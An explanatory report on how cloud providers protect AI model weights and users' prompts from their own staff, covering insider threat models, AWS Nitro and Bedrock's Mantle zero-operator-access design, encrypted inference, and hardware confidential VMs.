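# Protecting AI model weights and customer data from cloud insiders: zero operator access and hardware isolation

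## What could a cloud employee reach when an AI model runs on rented servers?

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns the buildings, the machines and the software that manages them, and customers pay to run their own programs there. Many artificial intelligence (AI) services run on these rented machines. Even Apple, in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, described moving part of the AI service used by its phones and computers onto Google's cloud.

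An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces at great expense. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. When the model runs on a rented server, that server holds the weights and everything users type into the model. A cloud insider, or operator, is anyone with staff access at the cloud provider, including an attacker who has taken over that access.

### The three parties

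*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the interests of three parties in inference, the running of a trained model to answer a request. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to keep its weights and architecture secret. The data owner, who may be a single user or a hospital with patient files, wants to keep the prompts and answers private. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot read the model or the data.

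The company hosting a model can also have secrets to protect. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is written for businesses that run another company's model on their own premises, and it bars the model's supplier from the host's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs.

How much the provider handles depends on what it sells. It may rent out virtual machines, AI chips and storage, on which the model owner builds a service, or it may run the whole service itself, as Amazon does with Bedrock. If it serves a model it trained itself, only the data owner has secrets to keep from the provider.

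### From storage to the accelerator

Data is at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it is moving over a network, and in use while a chip is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two states.

The weights start as an encrypted file in the provider's storage. A key management service (KMS) holds the file's encryption key and controls who may use it. When the model owner starts a server, the server fetches the file, gets the key from the KMS or has the KMS decrypt it, and writes the decrypted weights to its main processor's memory. It then copies them to the accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that does most of the model's arithmetic. The weights stay in the accelerator's memory as long as the service runs.

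A prompt reaches the accelerator by a different route. The user's device encrypts it with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. At the edge of the provider's network, a load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, often removes that encryption before passing the request to a server. The server's processor turns the text into numbers and sends them to the accelerator, and the answer comes back the same way.

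The model's weights and the customer's prompt both have to be readable on the server because the model does arithmetic on them. Suppose that one number from the prompt is 3 and the weight that applies to it is 0.2. The model has to compute their product, 0.6. Ordinary encryption replaces each number with a random-looking string, and no one could recover 0.6 from the product of the two strings. The software therefore has to decrypt the numbers first. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of its own AI servers, explains that AI can't use the kind of end-to-end encryption that messaging services use because the hardware needs the user's request in unencrypted form.

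An insider would have to steal prompts and weights in different ways. A prompt is only a few kilobytes, but it sits briefly on one server among many, so an insider targeting a particular user must have access to the right server at the right moment, or to a point such as the load balancer where all requests pass. The weights are the same on every server that runs the model and they stay there, but they are much larger. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and at one byte each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte.

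### How staff administer a conventional server

Cloud providers commonly use software called a hypervisor to divide one physical server, the host, into several simulated computers called virtual machines (VMs). According to Amazon Web Services' *Traditional virtualization primer*, a VM runs most of its instructions directly on the processor, and the hypervisor steps in only for sensitive ones, such as changes to the processor's control registers.

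A hypervisor of this sort provides no disk or network connection. In the conventional design, a separate, privileged VM with a general-purpose operating system provides both by imitating the devices that the customers' VMs expect. It also runs the provider's management software. In Xen, a widely used hypervisor, this VM is called dom0, and Amazon's early cloud servers had one that ran Linux. An administrator who logs in there is working at a layer below every customer's VM on the host. The customer's passwords and firewalls offer no protection, because they operate inside the VM, and the layer below decides which memory the VM gets and who else may look at it. *Security Model*, by Cohere, a company that sells AI models to businesses, states that without special hardware protection the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory".

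Providers give employees this access to keep the machines running. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* lists many duties for the platform operator, including firmware, storage, monitoring and incident response. According to Apple, engineers watch performance figures continuously, and in an outage they log in remotely, typically through a command-line tool called SSH, with emergency "break-glass" rights that exceed their normal ones. Apple concedes that the controls on who gets these rights may be well designed, but says hardly anything can limit what an engineer does once the session is open. Apple wrote this to introduce a rival design, so it had reason to emphasize the weaknesses, but the tools it names are standard.

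| Means of access | Ordinary purpose | What an insider could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancer that removes TLS | Spreading requests, troubleshooting | Requests from thousands of users, by switching on a log |
| Remote login to the server | Repairs, emergency backups | Files, prompts, keys and weights that running programs hold |
| Memory dump | Finding the cause of a crash | Whatever the memory held at that moment |
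| Debugging tools on the accelerator | Tuning and fault-finding | Weights and prompts in the accelerator's memory |
| Control of the hypervisor | Starting, stopping and moving VMs | The memory of any VM on the host |
| Control plane | Creating, duplicating and reconfiguring services | A duplicate of the machine, or permission to use a key |

The control plane is the set of administrative interfaces through which people manage cloud services without logging in to any server. It is easy to overlook because its users never need to touch the memory that holds the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to give themselves access, and asks the key management service (KMS) to decrypt the weights,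 all without breaking the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat a compromise of the provider itself as the same danger, so a model owner who keeps the key with the company that hosts the weights has to trust that company's control plane as well.

### Four kinds of insider

Four sorts of people or organisations could use these routes, and a defence that stops one of them may do nothing against another.

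The most familiar insider threat is an employee who is curious or has been bribed. This person has valid credentials and knows the systems, but can be identified and has a job to lose, so access logs and the prospect of dismissal are some deterrent. Most staff have only the access their jobs require. Employees can also expose data through carelessness. Apple gives the example of an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage and accidentally copies users' data.

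An outsider who steals an employee's credentials gets the same access as the employee. Apple notes that ransomware gangs routinely target administrators' credentials for this purpose. Company rules don't restrain such an attacker, and log entries lead investigators to the employee whose password was stolen. Only the technical limits on the account still restrict what the attacker can do.

Restrictions on remote login do not prevent attacks by people with physical access to the hardware, such as technicians, who may not even have a login. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names two of the classic methods. In a cold-boot attack, the technician cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. In a direct memory access attack, a device plugged into the server reads memory without going through the main processor, and therefore without the operating system's permission.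 Someone in the supply chain could also tamper with the machine before it reaches the data centre.

The last case is the provider acting as a company, by its own choice or because a court or government compels it. Unlike the other three, it can change the system. It writes the hypervisor, issues the updates, buys the hardware and often runs the KMS. A new software version could begin to log prompts, and outside researchers would have no way to notice, as Apple says of conventional AI services. In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs of all ChatGPT users, including chats they had deleted, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. That order went to the company running the AI service, not to its cloud provider, but any company that holds readable data could face a similar demand. The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that a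 subpoena cannot extract data that a provider is unable to decrypt. That is true, but only if the provider also cannot quietly replace the software that makes decryption impossible.

### The vocabulary of the defences

Zero operator access (ZOA) is a design that makes the provider's staff technically unable to read customer data, rather than just forbidding them to. The best-known attempt is the Nitro System, which AWS designed to eliminate administrator access to customers' virtual machines.

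A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. The hardware also switches off debugging features inside it. It provides attestation, a signed statement about which software is running, so that a customer or another party can check that it is the right program. The statement contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes. Each is a short fingerprint of a piece of software that changes if anyone alters the software. Confidential computing is the protection of data in use using an attested TEE.

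The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* shows how these parts fit together in an Amazon product that carves a small sealed VM, the enclave, out of a customer's larger one:

1. Software computes hashes of the whole enclave image and of the operating-system parts within it.
2. Amazon's hypervisor places these measurements in an attestation document and signs it.
3. The enclave presents the document to a KMS, which checks it before it allows the use of a key.

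If an insider altered the enclave's program, its hash would change, and a key management service (KMS) with a suitable policy would refuse the enclave's request. But an insider who controlled the hypervisor could sign a false attestation document. The hypervisor is therefore part of the trusted computing base (TCB), all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A smaller TCB has fewer places where a mistake could break that protection.

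Even a correct trusted computing base (TCB) may leave a side channel, which leaks information through timing, power use or shared hardware rather than through a permitted read. For example, when two programs share a processor's fast cache memory, one can time its own reads and infer from the delays which data the other has just used.

### Computing on encrypted data

If it were fast enough, fully homomorphic encryption would keep a prompt unreadable to all four insiders without trusted hardware on the server. It lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. From Enc(*a*) and Enc(*b*), the encrypted forms of two numbers, the server can compute Enc(*a* + *b*) and Enc(*a* × *b*) without learning *a* or *b*. Additions and multiplications are enough to approximate a neural network, so a server could compute an answer that only the user can decrypt.

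Computing on encrypted data is slow, partly because each ciphertext consists of very large polynomials. Each ciphertext also carries a little random noise, which grows as the computation proceeds. The server has to refresh the ciphertext before the noise makes the message unreadable, and this step, called bootstrapping, is the slowest part of the work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that computing on encrypted data was not mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale.

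In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, Kun (2026) reported progress on software that he and colleagues at Google are building to convert ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. On a single processor thread, a three-layer network for detecting card fraud, so small that it needed no bootstrapping, took about 2 seconds on encrypted input and half a millisecond on plain input, a slowdown of 4,000 times. A recommendation model slowed down less, taking about 500 milliseconds on encrypted input with one GPU, some 50 times longer than the plain version on an ordinary processor.

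Language models are much larger. On 30 November 2026 the Belgian start-up Belfort released Bel-0, which De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, presented as the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data, and as more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Both are the company's own claims. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta has published. Belfort's *Current limitations* is candid about the rest:

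- Bel-0 produces 1.7 tokens (word fragments) per second, for one user at a time.
- Prompt and answer together may not exceed 513 tokens.
- Each separate user key would require about 45 gigabytes of auxiliary keys on the server. The public preview avoids this by giving everyone the same secret key, and so it protects nobody's data yet.

Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions* cites a WIRED estimate that Bel-0 costs Belfort more than 600 times as much to run as a conventional model and is about 70 times slower. The largest current models have dozens to hundreds of times as many parameters as Bel-0.

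More hardware will speed up encrypted inference, but not automatically. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system's plans for splitting encrypted inference across several GPUs ran slower on eight GPUs than on four, because the links between them were too slow. Intel has demonstrated a dedicated chip that it says runs seven basic operations at 1,074 to 5,547 times the speed of a 24-core server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. Those figures are not for a whole model.

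Model owners face another problem besides speed. Kun's fraud detector encrypts the input but not the weights, so the server's operator could copy the model. Encrypting the weights too would make every multiplication require more computation. Because the prompt and the weights belong to different parties, they would also have to agree on whose key decrypts the result.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) add far less delay. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, measured less than 1% added delay when a 32-billion-parameter model processed prompts of about 8,000 tokens inside a protected NVIDIA GPU. The software was an unaudited research prototype. Its users also have to trust NVIDIA's hardware, because the prompt is decrypted inside the protected area.

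## How does a provider take away its own staff's access?

In the conventional design, staff can most easily reach a customer's memory through the privileged virtual machine that handles disks, networking and management. Amazon's Nitro System has no such machine. Amazon moved the work onto separate circuit boards and left nothing on the customer's processor that a person could log in to. The main public description of the design is AWS's 2024 whitepaper, *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*, so most of what outsiders know about Nitro comes from Amazon itself.

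### Separate computers inside the server

Customers' VMs run on the server's main board. One or more Nitro Cards sit next to it. Each card is a self-contained computer with its own chip and firmware (the low-level software that operates a device), according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. One type of card handles the network, another handles remote disks, and a third handles disks inside the server. A VM exchanges data directly with a card, which appears to the VM as an ordinary disk or network device.

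The cards also encrypt disks and network traffic. The keys exist in readable form only in a card's protected memory, where neither Amazon's staff nor any program on the main processor can reach them. An insider who copies a disk therefore gets encrypted data. So does someone who taps the traffic between two servers, provided both servers have recent enough cards.

One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only connection between the server and the systems that manage EC2, Amazon's service for renting VMs. When the server starts, the controller checks each stage of its own firmware before running it. If anything has changed, the remaining data stays encrypted and the server goes out of service. If its own firmware passes, the controller then checks the main board's firmware.

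The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board and holds the main processors in reset until the controller has finished its checks. While the server is running, the chip intercepts every attempt to write to the components that store firmware. This matters most when Amazon rents out a whole machine with no hypervisor, because the customer then controls the main processor completely. On an ordinary server, that customer could plant altered firmware that would still be there when the next customer arrived. On his blog Perspectives, the Amazon engineer James Hamilton explains that Amazon avoided the error-prone job of deciding which firmware changes to permit by blocking all changes from the main processor and making every update through Nitro.

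Only a small hypervisor remains on the main processor. It divides memory and processor cores among the VMs, assigns devices such as GPUs to them, and starts and stops them on command from the controller. It has no network software, general-purpose file system, device drivers or shell (the program that accepts typed commands). An attacker who found a bug in it might still run code with high privileges, but would have few tools there and no direct connection to the outside.

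The hypervisor still controls which memory belongs to which VM, so a bug in that code could expose one customer's data to another. Amazon has moved this job into a smaller component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists it as a 2026 launch with formally verified isolation.

### A repair without a login

AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's VM, or read data on its encrypted disks. Staff maintain the servers through a fixed set of administrative commands. Suppose that a server has a failing component and an engineer wants to stop a customer's VM so that it can start again on another machine. Amazon's descriptions imply roughly this sequence:

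1. The engineer signs in from a managed workstation with a hardware security token and receives credentials that expire after a short time. Amazon doesn't use shared team accounts, so the logs identify a person. AWS says that sensitive operations also need the approval of more than one person.
2. The EC2 control plane sends a stop command to the server's Nitro Controller over a dedicated, encrypted network. Each part of the control plane has permission only for the commands it needs.
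3. The controller checks who sent the command, whether the sender may use it, and whether its parameters are valid. It also logs the command.
4. The controller passes the order to the hypervisor over a private channel inside the server, and the hypervisor stops the VM.
5. The control plane collects the result and the logs.

Unlike someone with a conventional remote login, the engineer can run only prewritten commands, and according to AWS, none of them returns customer data. The same limit applies to anyone who steals the engineer's credentials.

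The thief could still do damage, because the commands that staff need for maintenance, such as stopping VMs or taking servers out of service, work just as well for sabotage. NCC Group, a security consultancy that Amazon hired to review the design, describes this as a deliberate trade-off, in which a malicious compromise should have about the same effect as a small hardware failure. A model owner might lose a server for a while, but its secrets would not be exposed.

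According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Nitro hypervisor and controller only respond to commands and never open connections themselves. Performance figures and logs also stay on the controller until the control plane requests them. If either component tries to open a connection, the attempt must come from a bug or a break-in, and it sets off an alarm. The alarm covers only these management channels. An attacker who has broken into the model owner's software could still send the weights out through the VM's own network connection, which has to carry traffic for the service to work.

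Restrictions on the server also don't stop an attack through the control plane, such as the key policy change that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described. Amazon uses a mechanism called Forward Access Sessions to guard against such attacks by its own staff. When one Amazon service acts for a customer in another, it must present cryptographic proof that the customer authorised the operation, and AWS says that no super-user key can bypass this requirement. This makes an attack harder for an Amazon insider, but someone who has taken over the customer's administrator account can give the authorisation themselves.

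Amazon handles the separate problem of technicians with physical access mainly through guards and procedures. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* lists video surveillance, escorts for visitors, routine audits of the entry logs, and at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before anyone reaches the data centre floor. Storage devices can't leave the building until staff have wiped or destroyed them. These conventional precautions are sensible, and they make misuse difficult and visible, but not technically impossible.

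### Who can change the software?

If staff can't log in to a server, they can only make it do something new by changing its software. Liguori, a vice president at Amazon, writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and that no employee can put code on a host directly.

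The signature is a number that Amazon computes from the software with a secret key. A server can check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a single byte of the software. An engineer who wants to change the hypervisor therefore has to submit the change to the same pipeline as everyone else. AWS lists change controls, approvals by several people, and logs that no one can edit among its operational safeguards. Separate teams run the access controls and the monitoring, so nobody can both grant themselves access and hide the evidence.

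All this makes the deployment pipeline the most sensitive point in the system. A signature shows that the software came through the pipeline and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is harmless. If an insider got a hypervisor through the pipeline that copied customers' memory to a hidden location, every server would accept it. Customers would probably not notice, because Amazon can replace the whole hypervisor while their VMs keep running, a feature that lets it fix security holes quickly.

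Requiring several people to approve a change helps only to the extent that they judge it independently. If one engineer in a thousand would knowingly approve a malicious change, the chance that two reviewers picked at random would both approve it is one in a million. But an insider who can choose a friend as the second reviewer, or who has stolen two people's credentials, is much more likely to succeed. A skilled attacker might also submit a change that looks like an ordinary bug, which honest reviewers would approve. And whoever controls the signing key or the machines that build the software may not need the reviewers' approval.

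These controls don't restrain the company itself, which appoints the reviewers and owns the signing key. AWS says its interfaces protect customer data from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". This is plausible if an employee is coerced, because employees have no command that would produce the data. It is less plausible if the company is ordered to deploy a new version of the software.

### Sharing cores and caches with other customers

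Anyone can rent a VM from Amazon, including an attacker who hopes to land on the same server as a valuable model and learn something through a side channel. Such attacks usually require the attacker and the victim to share part of the processor. A modern processor has many cores, each of which can often run two threads at once. The small, fast L1 and L2 caches normally belong to a single core, while the larger, slower L3 cache serves several.

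AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that most VMs have exclusive use of their cores for as long as they run on a server, so no other customer uses those cores' L1 and L2 caches. A c5.4xlarge VM, for example, gets eight cores (16 threads) and 32 gibibytes of memory. Amazon's hypervisor also doesn't keep a single shared copy of data that several VMs have in common. Some hypervisors do this to save memory, but it can reveal what another VM has stored.

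One exception is Amazon's cheaper "burstable" VMs, such as the T3 type, which can take turns on a core but never use it at the same time. The hypervisor clears the traces of one VM before running the next. Another exception is the A1 type, where VMs on the same server share the L2 cache, the last cache before main memory.

The L3 cache is the larger gap. Some sizes of VM share parts of it with neighbours, although AWS says they don't use the same parts simultaneously. Customers can work out which sizes from the processor layout. On a typical server with two Intel processors, a VM half the size of the largest one fills a whole processor and has its L3 to itself. Customers can also pay for a server that runs nobody else's VMs. AWS is right that its policy rules out attacks that depend on a shared core, as most published attacks do, but the claim doesn't extend to every cache. An AI service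 that fills a whole server has no neighbours, but the smaller VMs that support it, which might route prompts or handle keys, are more exposed.

Nitro's cards handle networking and storage, so the data they process for those tasks never enters the main processor's caches. The hypervisor also keeps customers' memory out of its own address space, the range of memory it can refer to directly. AWS says this made Nitro naturally immune to L1 Terminal Fault, an attack on Intel processors that required extensive changes to some other hypervisors.

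### Mantle, the engine behind Amazon Bedrock

Nitro keeps Amazon's staff out of customers' VMs, but Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, uses VMs that belong to Amazon. A Bedrock engineer could therefore be the legitimate administrator of one, with the same right to log in that any EC2 customer has. Nitro wouldn't block that login, so Amazon had to remove it as well.

AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025) describes how AWS removed its own staff's access in Mantle, a new engine for running models on Bedrock. AWS doesn't install the usual tools for interactive access anywhere in Mantle, including SSH, serial consoles and its own Session Manager. Updates to the inference software must be signed, and AWS verifies the signature before deploying them. Mantle's machines run in a locked-down configuration that nobody can change while they are running.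 The services that handle weights and prompts also produce signed measurements of their software using NitroTPM, a virtual version of the security chip found in many computers.

AWS says that prompts stay encrypted all the way to the Mantle service but does not say which machine inside the service decrypts them. If a load balancer does, it needs the same restrictions as the servers that run the model.

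AWS also doesn't describe any way for a Bedrock customer to check Mantle's measurements. Customers can use the same attestation feature on their own VMs, but inside Bedrock, Amazon appears to check the software itself. If so, the measurements can help Amazon catch a rogue engineer, but they are much less useful to a customer who wants proof that Amazon is running the software it has described.

Mantle now covers more of Bedrock than it did at first. Programs reach Bedrock through one of two web addresses, or endpoints. In February 2026, AWS presented Mantle as the engine behind the newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle (AWS, 2026). By late November, AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* stated that the older endpoint, bedrock-runtime, also uses Mantle. Existing applications on the older endpoint should therefore get the same protection without code changes.

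### Are the weights protected as well as the prompts?

Amazon's firmest promises are about prompts. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (April 2026) promised that prompts and responses are "never visible to Anthropic or AWS operators". Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* uses the term "zero operator access" differently, to mean that Anthropic's own personnel can't reach the machines that run the model. That reassures a user who doesn't trust Anthropic, but it doesn't address whether Amazon's staff could copy Anthropic's weights.

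Public statements about weights are less detailed. AWS says that attestation covers the Mantle services that handle them, and that no operator can sign in to the underlying machines. Wilson, another Amazon vice president, told a 2026 conference that inference must happen without exposing inputs or weights to operators, but he listed this as one of the challenges AI brings. Weights in a Mantle server's memory are probably about as safe from Amazon's staff as the prompts beside them, if no operator can sign in to copy either.

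The weights also exist outside that memory, because Amazon receives each model as files that it has to store and distribute. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Bedrock has one deployment account per model provider in each region, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. After a provider delivers a model, Amazon copies the provider's software into those accounts, and the provider has no access to them. This keeps Anthropic from seeing the prompts of Bedrock's customers, but it also means that Anthropic can't log in to see how Amazon is looking after its model. The published account of Mantle doesn't say who at Amazon can handle the delivered files or change the policy on the key that encrypts them.

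The promise is clearer for a model owner who rents EC2 servers instead of using Bedrock. Amazon defines customer data as content that customers transfer to it for processing, storage or hosting. Weights that a customer uploads to its own VM plainly fit that definition, so all of Nitro's restrictions apply to them. The remaining insiders are the model owner's own administrators, and AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to build a VM that shuts them out too.

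### When someone has to read the prompts

Amazon has made an exception to its promise about prompts. At the beginning of June 2026, AWS still described its Bedrock misuse checks as fully automated, with no human access to what users typed. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to AWS, customers who wanted to use Fable 5 through Bedrock had to let Amazon share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, because Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that neither model had any other setting.

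The security firm Securosis objected strongly. Many regulated companies had chosen Bedrock because model providers never saw their data. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* pointed out that one command could change the setting for a whole account. Anyone with the right key could send that command, possibly before the company's security team had heard of the feature.

Amazon has since stopped this sharing. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS doesn't currently pass content to model providers, and that Amazon's own staff carry out the review Anthropic requires for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. This addresses customers' worries about Anthropic, but the people who may now read the prompts work for the cloud provider, whose staff zero operator access is supposed to exclude. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* acknowledges this by describing Bedrock as having zero operator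 access "subject to" its arrangements for detecting abuse. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and staff may review whatever its automatic classifiers flag.

The exception is limited. Customers must opt in to use these models, and an organisation can block the setting for all its accounts. A programme exempted qualifying large customers from storage until the end of 2026. For many other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon stores nothing whatever the customer's setting. The reviewers work from stored copies, so Mantle's servers can remain closed to them, and the arrangement doesn't give them the weights. Still, "zero operator access" does not fully apply to some of the most capable models on Bedrock.

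### Asking the customer first

For many of their cloud services, Google and Microsoft instead let customers approve or refuse employees' requests to see customer data. Google's Access Approval requires an employee to get the customer's permission before seeing its content, and a companion product, Access Transparency, logs what Google's staff did and why. Microsoft uses Customer Lockbox when a support engineer can't solve a problem without access to customer data. Microsoft first approves the request internally, then sends it to someone the customer has designated. Lockbox doesn't cover some emergencies and legal demands for data.

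These products leave staff a way to reach customer data but require the customer's approval to use it. Customers can approve or refuse access and see a record of it, which is much better than not knowing it happened. But the protection depends on the approval software working correctly, on staff having no other route to the data, and on the customer being able to judge whether an engineer's request is genuine. An attacker who bypasses the approval step can use the existing tool to read data. In a zero-operator-access design that tool should not exist, so the attacker would have to build one and get it through the deployment pipeline.

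Approaches differ more by product than by company. Google and Microsoft also rent out machines with trusted execution environments, which are meant to shut their staff out by technical means. Amazon doesn't claim zero operator access for every service. AWS lists its key management service, EC2 and three others as examples of services that have it, and says it adds further controls when staff need to reach internal systems that may hold customer data. A company choosing a cloud has to check the particular service it will use.

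### The cost to debugging and incident response

AWS admits that it sometimes can't debug a subtle fault on Nitro where the fault occurs. Its staff then have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the problem on separate hardware built for debugging. AWS considers this the better trade-off, and says it therefore has to test its systems to a higher standard before release.

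A fault is harder to reproduce when it depends on conditions that exist only in the live system. An AI service might fail only under heavy load, or only when a long prompt arrives while certain accelerators are busy. EC2 customers can at least examine their own VMs, and Amazon provides a serial console to help. Bedrock customers have no VM to examine, and Mantle has no consoles, so Amazon's engineers have to rely on whatever measurements the software already reports.

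Security incidents raise the same difficulty with more at stake. AWS's *Security incident response* makes Amazon responsible for incidents in the Bedrock service itself. Investigators of a break-in usually want a copy of the affected machine's memory, because intruders often leave traces only there, but a command that makes such a copy could also be used to steal weights. Amazon's engineers therefore have to decide before an incident what the software will log. If they log too little, they may never learn what an intruder took. If the logs include prompts, staff can again read customer data without logging in to the machine.

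## Can the hardware shut out the provider itself, on processors and on AI accelerators?

Nitro keeps Amazon's staff out of customers' memory, but Amazon writes the hypervisor and can replace it while customers' virtual machines (VMs) are running. A confidential VM is meant to stay private even from a malicious hypervisor. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and limits what the hypervisor can do with it, so customers mainly have to trust the processor's maker.

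AMD's hardware isolation technology is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA. According to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the AMD and Intel versions arrived in the early 2020s, and the major clouds now use them widely.

### Managing memory without reading it

In a confidential VM, a circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The processor generates the key, and no software can read it. Programs inside the VM run as usual.

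AWS encrypts the memory of all its recent servers, but only VMs with SEV-SNP switched on have their own keys. A single key for the whole machine protects against a technician who pulls out the memory chips, but not against a malicious hypervisor, because the processor decrypts the data for any software that has permission to read its address. With a separate key for each VM, the hypervisor's own reads return only ciphertext.

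Encryption alone also doesn't stop a malicious hypervisor from making a VM leak its own data. The hypervisor controls which page of physical memory (usually 4 kilobytes) each address in the VM maps to. Suppose a web server in the VM is about to send a public file to a visitor. The hypervisor could remap the file's address to a different page of the VM's memory that holds a password. The processor would decrypt that page because the request came from the VM, and the web server would send the password instead of the file. Researchers used this trick against an earlier AMD design in 2018, in an attack called SEVered, which the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists in a timeline.

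SEV-SNP closes the gap with a table that records who owns each page. Handing over a page works like this:

1. The hypervisor picks a free page and enters it in the table under a particular VM and a particular address.
2. The VM accepts the page with a special instruction. Its operating system accepts only one page for each address.
3. Whenever the VM uses the page, the processor checks the table. If the hypervisor has swapped in a different page, the access fails and the VM gets an error.
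4. If the hypervisor tries to write to the page, the processor blocks the attempt.
5. To take the page back, the hypervisor changes the table entry, which cancels the VM's acceptance. The contents are still encrypted with the VM's key.

Intel gives this job to the TDX module, a small program signed by Intel that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor can't enter. The hypervisor asks the module to add or remove pages, and the module keeps the address tables for the VM's private memory. Arm's design has a similar monitor, and the hardware labels each page as usable by ordinary software or by a protected VM. Arm designs the architecture but other companies build many of the processors, so a customer has to trust both Arm and the manufacturer.

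The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time and can shut the VM down, so none of these designs protects against a provider that refuses service. The hypervisor can also move a running VM to another server. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that Google made this generally available for one family of confidential VMs in 2026, without exposing their memory.

A confidential VM also has to set aside some unprotected, shared pages for network cards and disks, which usually can't read its encrypted memory. The VM's software has to encrypt anything secret before putting it on those shared pages. Whatever protections the processor has, if a program writes decrypted weights to a shared page, the hypervisor can read them.

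### Trusting Amazon or trusting the chip maker

Amazon designs Nitro's protective hardware and also runs the data centre. With a confidential VM, the hardware that keeps the provider out usually comes from a different company.

| | Nitro | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the provider out of a VM's memory | Amazon's hypervisor, which has no login and no command that returns customer data | The processor, whichever hypervisor is running |
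| Who signs the attestation | Amazon | The chip maker, through a key built into the chip |
| Who could undo the protection with an update | Amazon | The chip maker |
| Whose guards protect the machine | Amazon's | The cloud provider's |

The argument for trusting a chip maker such as AMD or Intel is that no single company then has both the customer's data and control of the processor's secrets. If a court ordered Google to hand over the memory of a VM protected by Intel's TDX, Google would need Intel's help or a flaw in the protection to comply. Amazon could comply with the same order for a VM on Nitro by deploying a new hypervisor. In *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, Russinovich, Costa and colleagues (2021) argue from Microsoft's side for extending hardware-enforced cryptographic protection to data in use.

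Amazon's response, which Wilson gave at the 2026 conference, is that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". Customers can't inspect the inside of an AMD processor or a Nitro Card. AWS defines confidential computing as using specialised hardware and firmware to protect code and data from outside access during processing, and considers protection from the cloud operator its most important aspect. Nitro fits this definition without giving each VM its own memory encryption key.

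Amazon's Nitro also has a practical advantage, because its protection is on for every customer and requires no changes to their software. A confidential VM protects fully against a dishonest provider only if the customer checks the attestation, since otherwise the provider could start an ordinary VM and call it confidential. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC, 84% of respondents had difficulties validating attestation, VentureBeat reported.

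The chip makers' record counts against them too. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists attacks on SGX, an earlier Intel technology, in 2017 and 2018 and three more classes of attack in 2019. It treats Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as an exception because Amazon built them for the cloud, whereas SGX began as a desktop design. But Nitro may have fewer published attacks partly because fewer people have been able to try. Anyone can buy an Intel server and attack it in a laboratory for months, while outsiders can only rent a Nitro machine.

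With either approach, the customer must still trust the provider to keep the hardware physically secure. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that attestation from a cloud machine is insufficient, and that where these chips run matters because their physical security is brittle. It reports that someone built hardware to exploit this weakness in 2025. Russinovich and colleagues point out that large cloud providers control physical access more strictly than companies do on their own premises. Those controls help against thieves and disgruntled technicians, but much less against a provider that decides to attack its own machine.

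Nitro and a confidential VM are both reasonable choices for a model owner who mainly worries about a bribed employee or a stolen password. If the worry is the provider itself, acting willingly or under a court order, the case for the confidential VM is stronger, provided that the customer has someone other than the provider verify the attestation. Google now lets customers of its Confidential Space service use Intel's verifier for this. The two designs can also be combined. On an Amazon VM with SEV-SNP, a malicious hypervisor would still have to defeat AMD's encryption, and an outsider who knew of a flaw in AMD's chip would still have to get past Nitro.

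### A monitor that anyone can read

Tyche, a research system, isolates software without depending on special hardware. It puts a small open-source program, the monitor, underneath the cloud's hypervisor (Ghosn, Castes and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation*). The monitor runs at the highest privilege level on ordinary processors and controls which software can use each region of memory.

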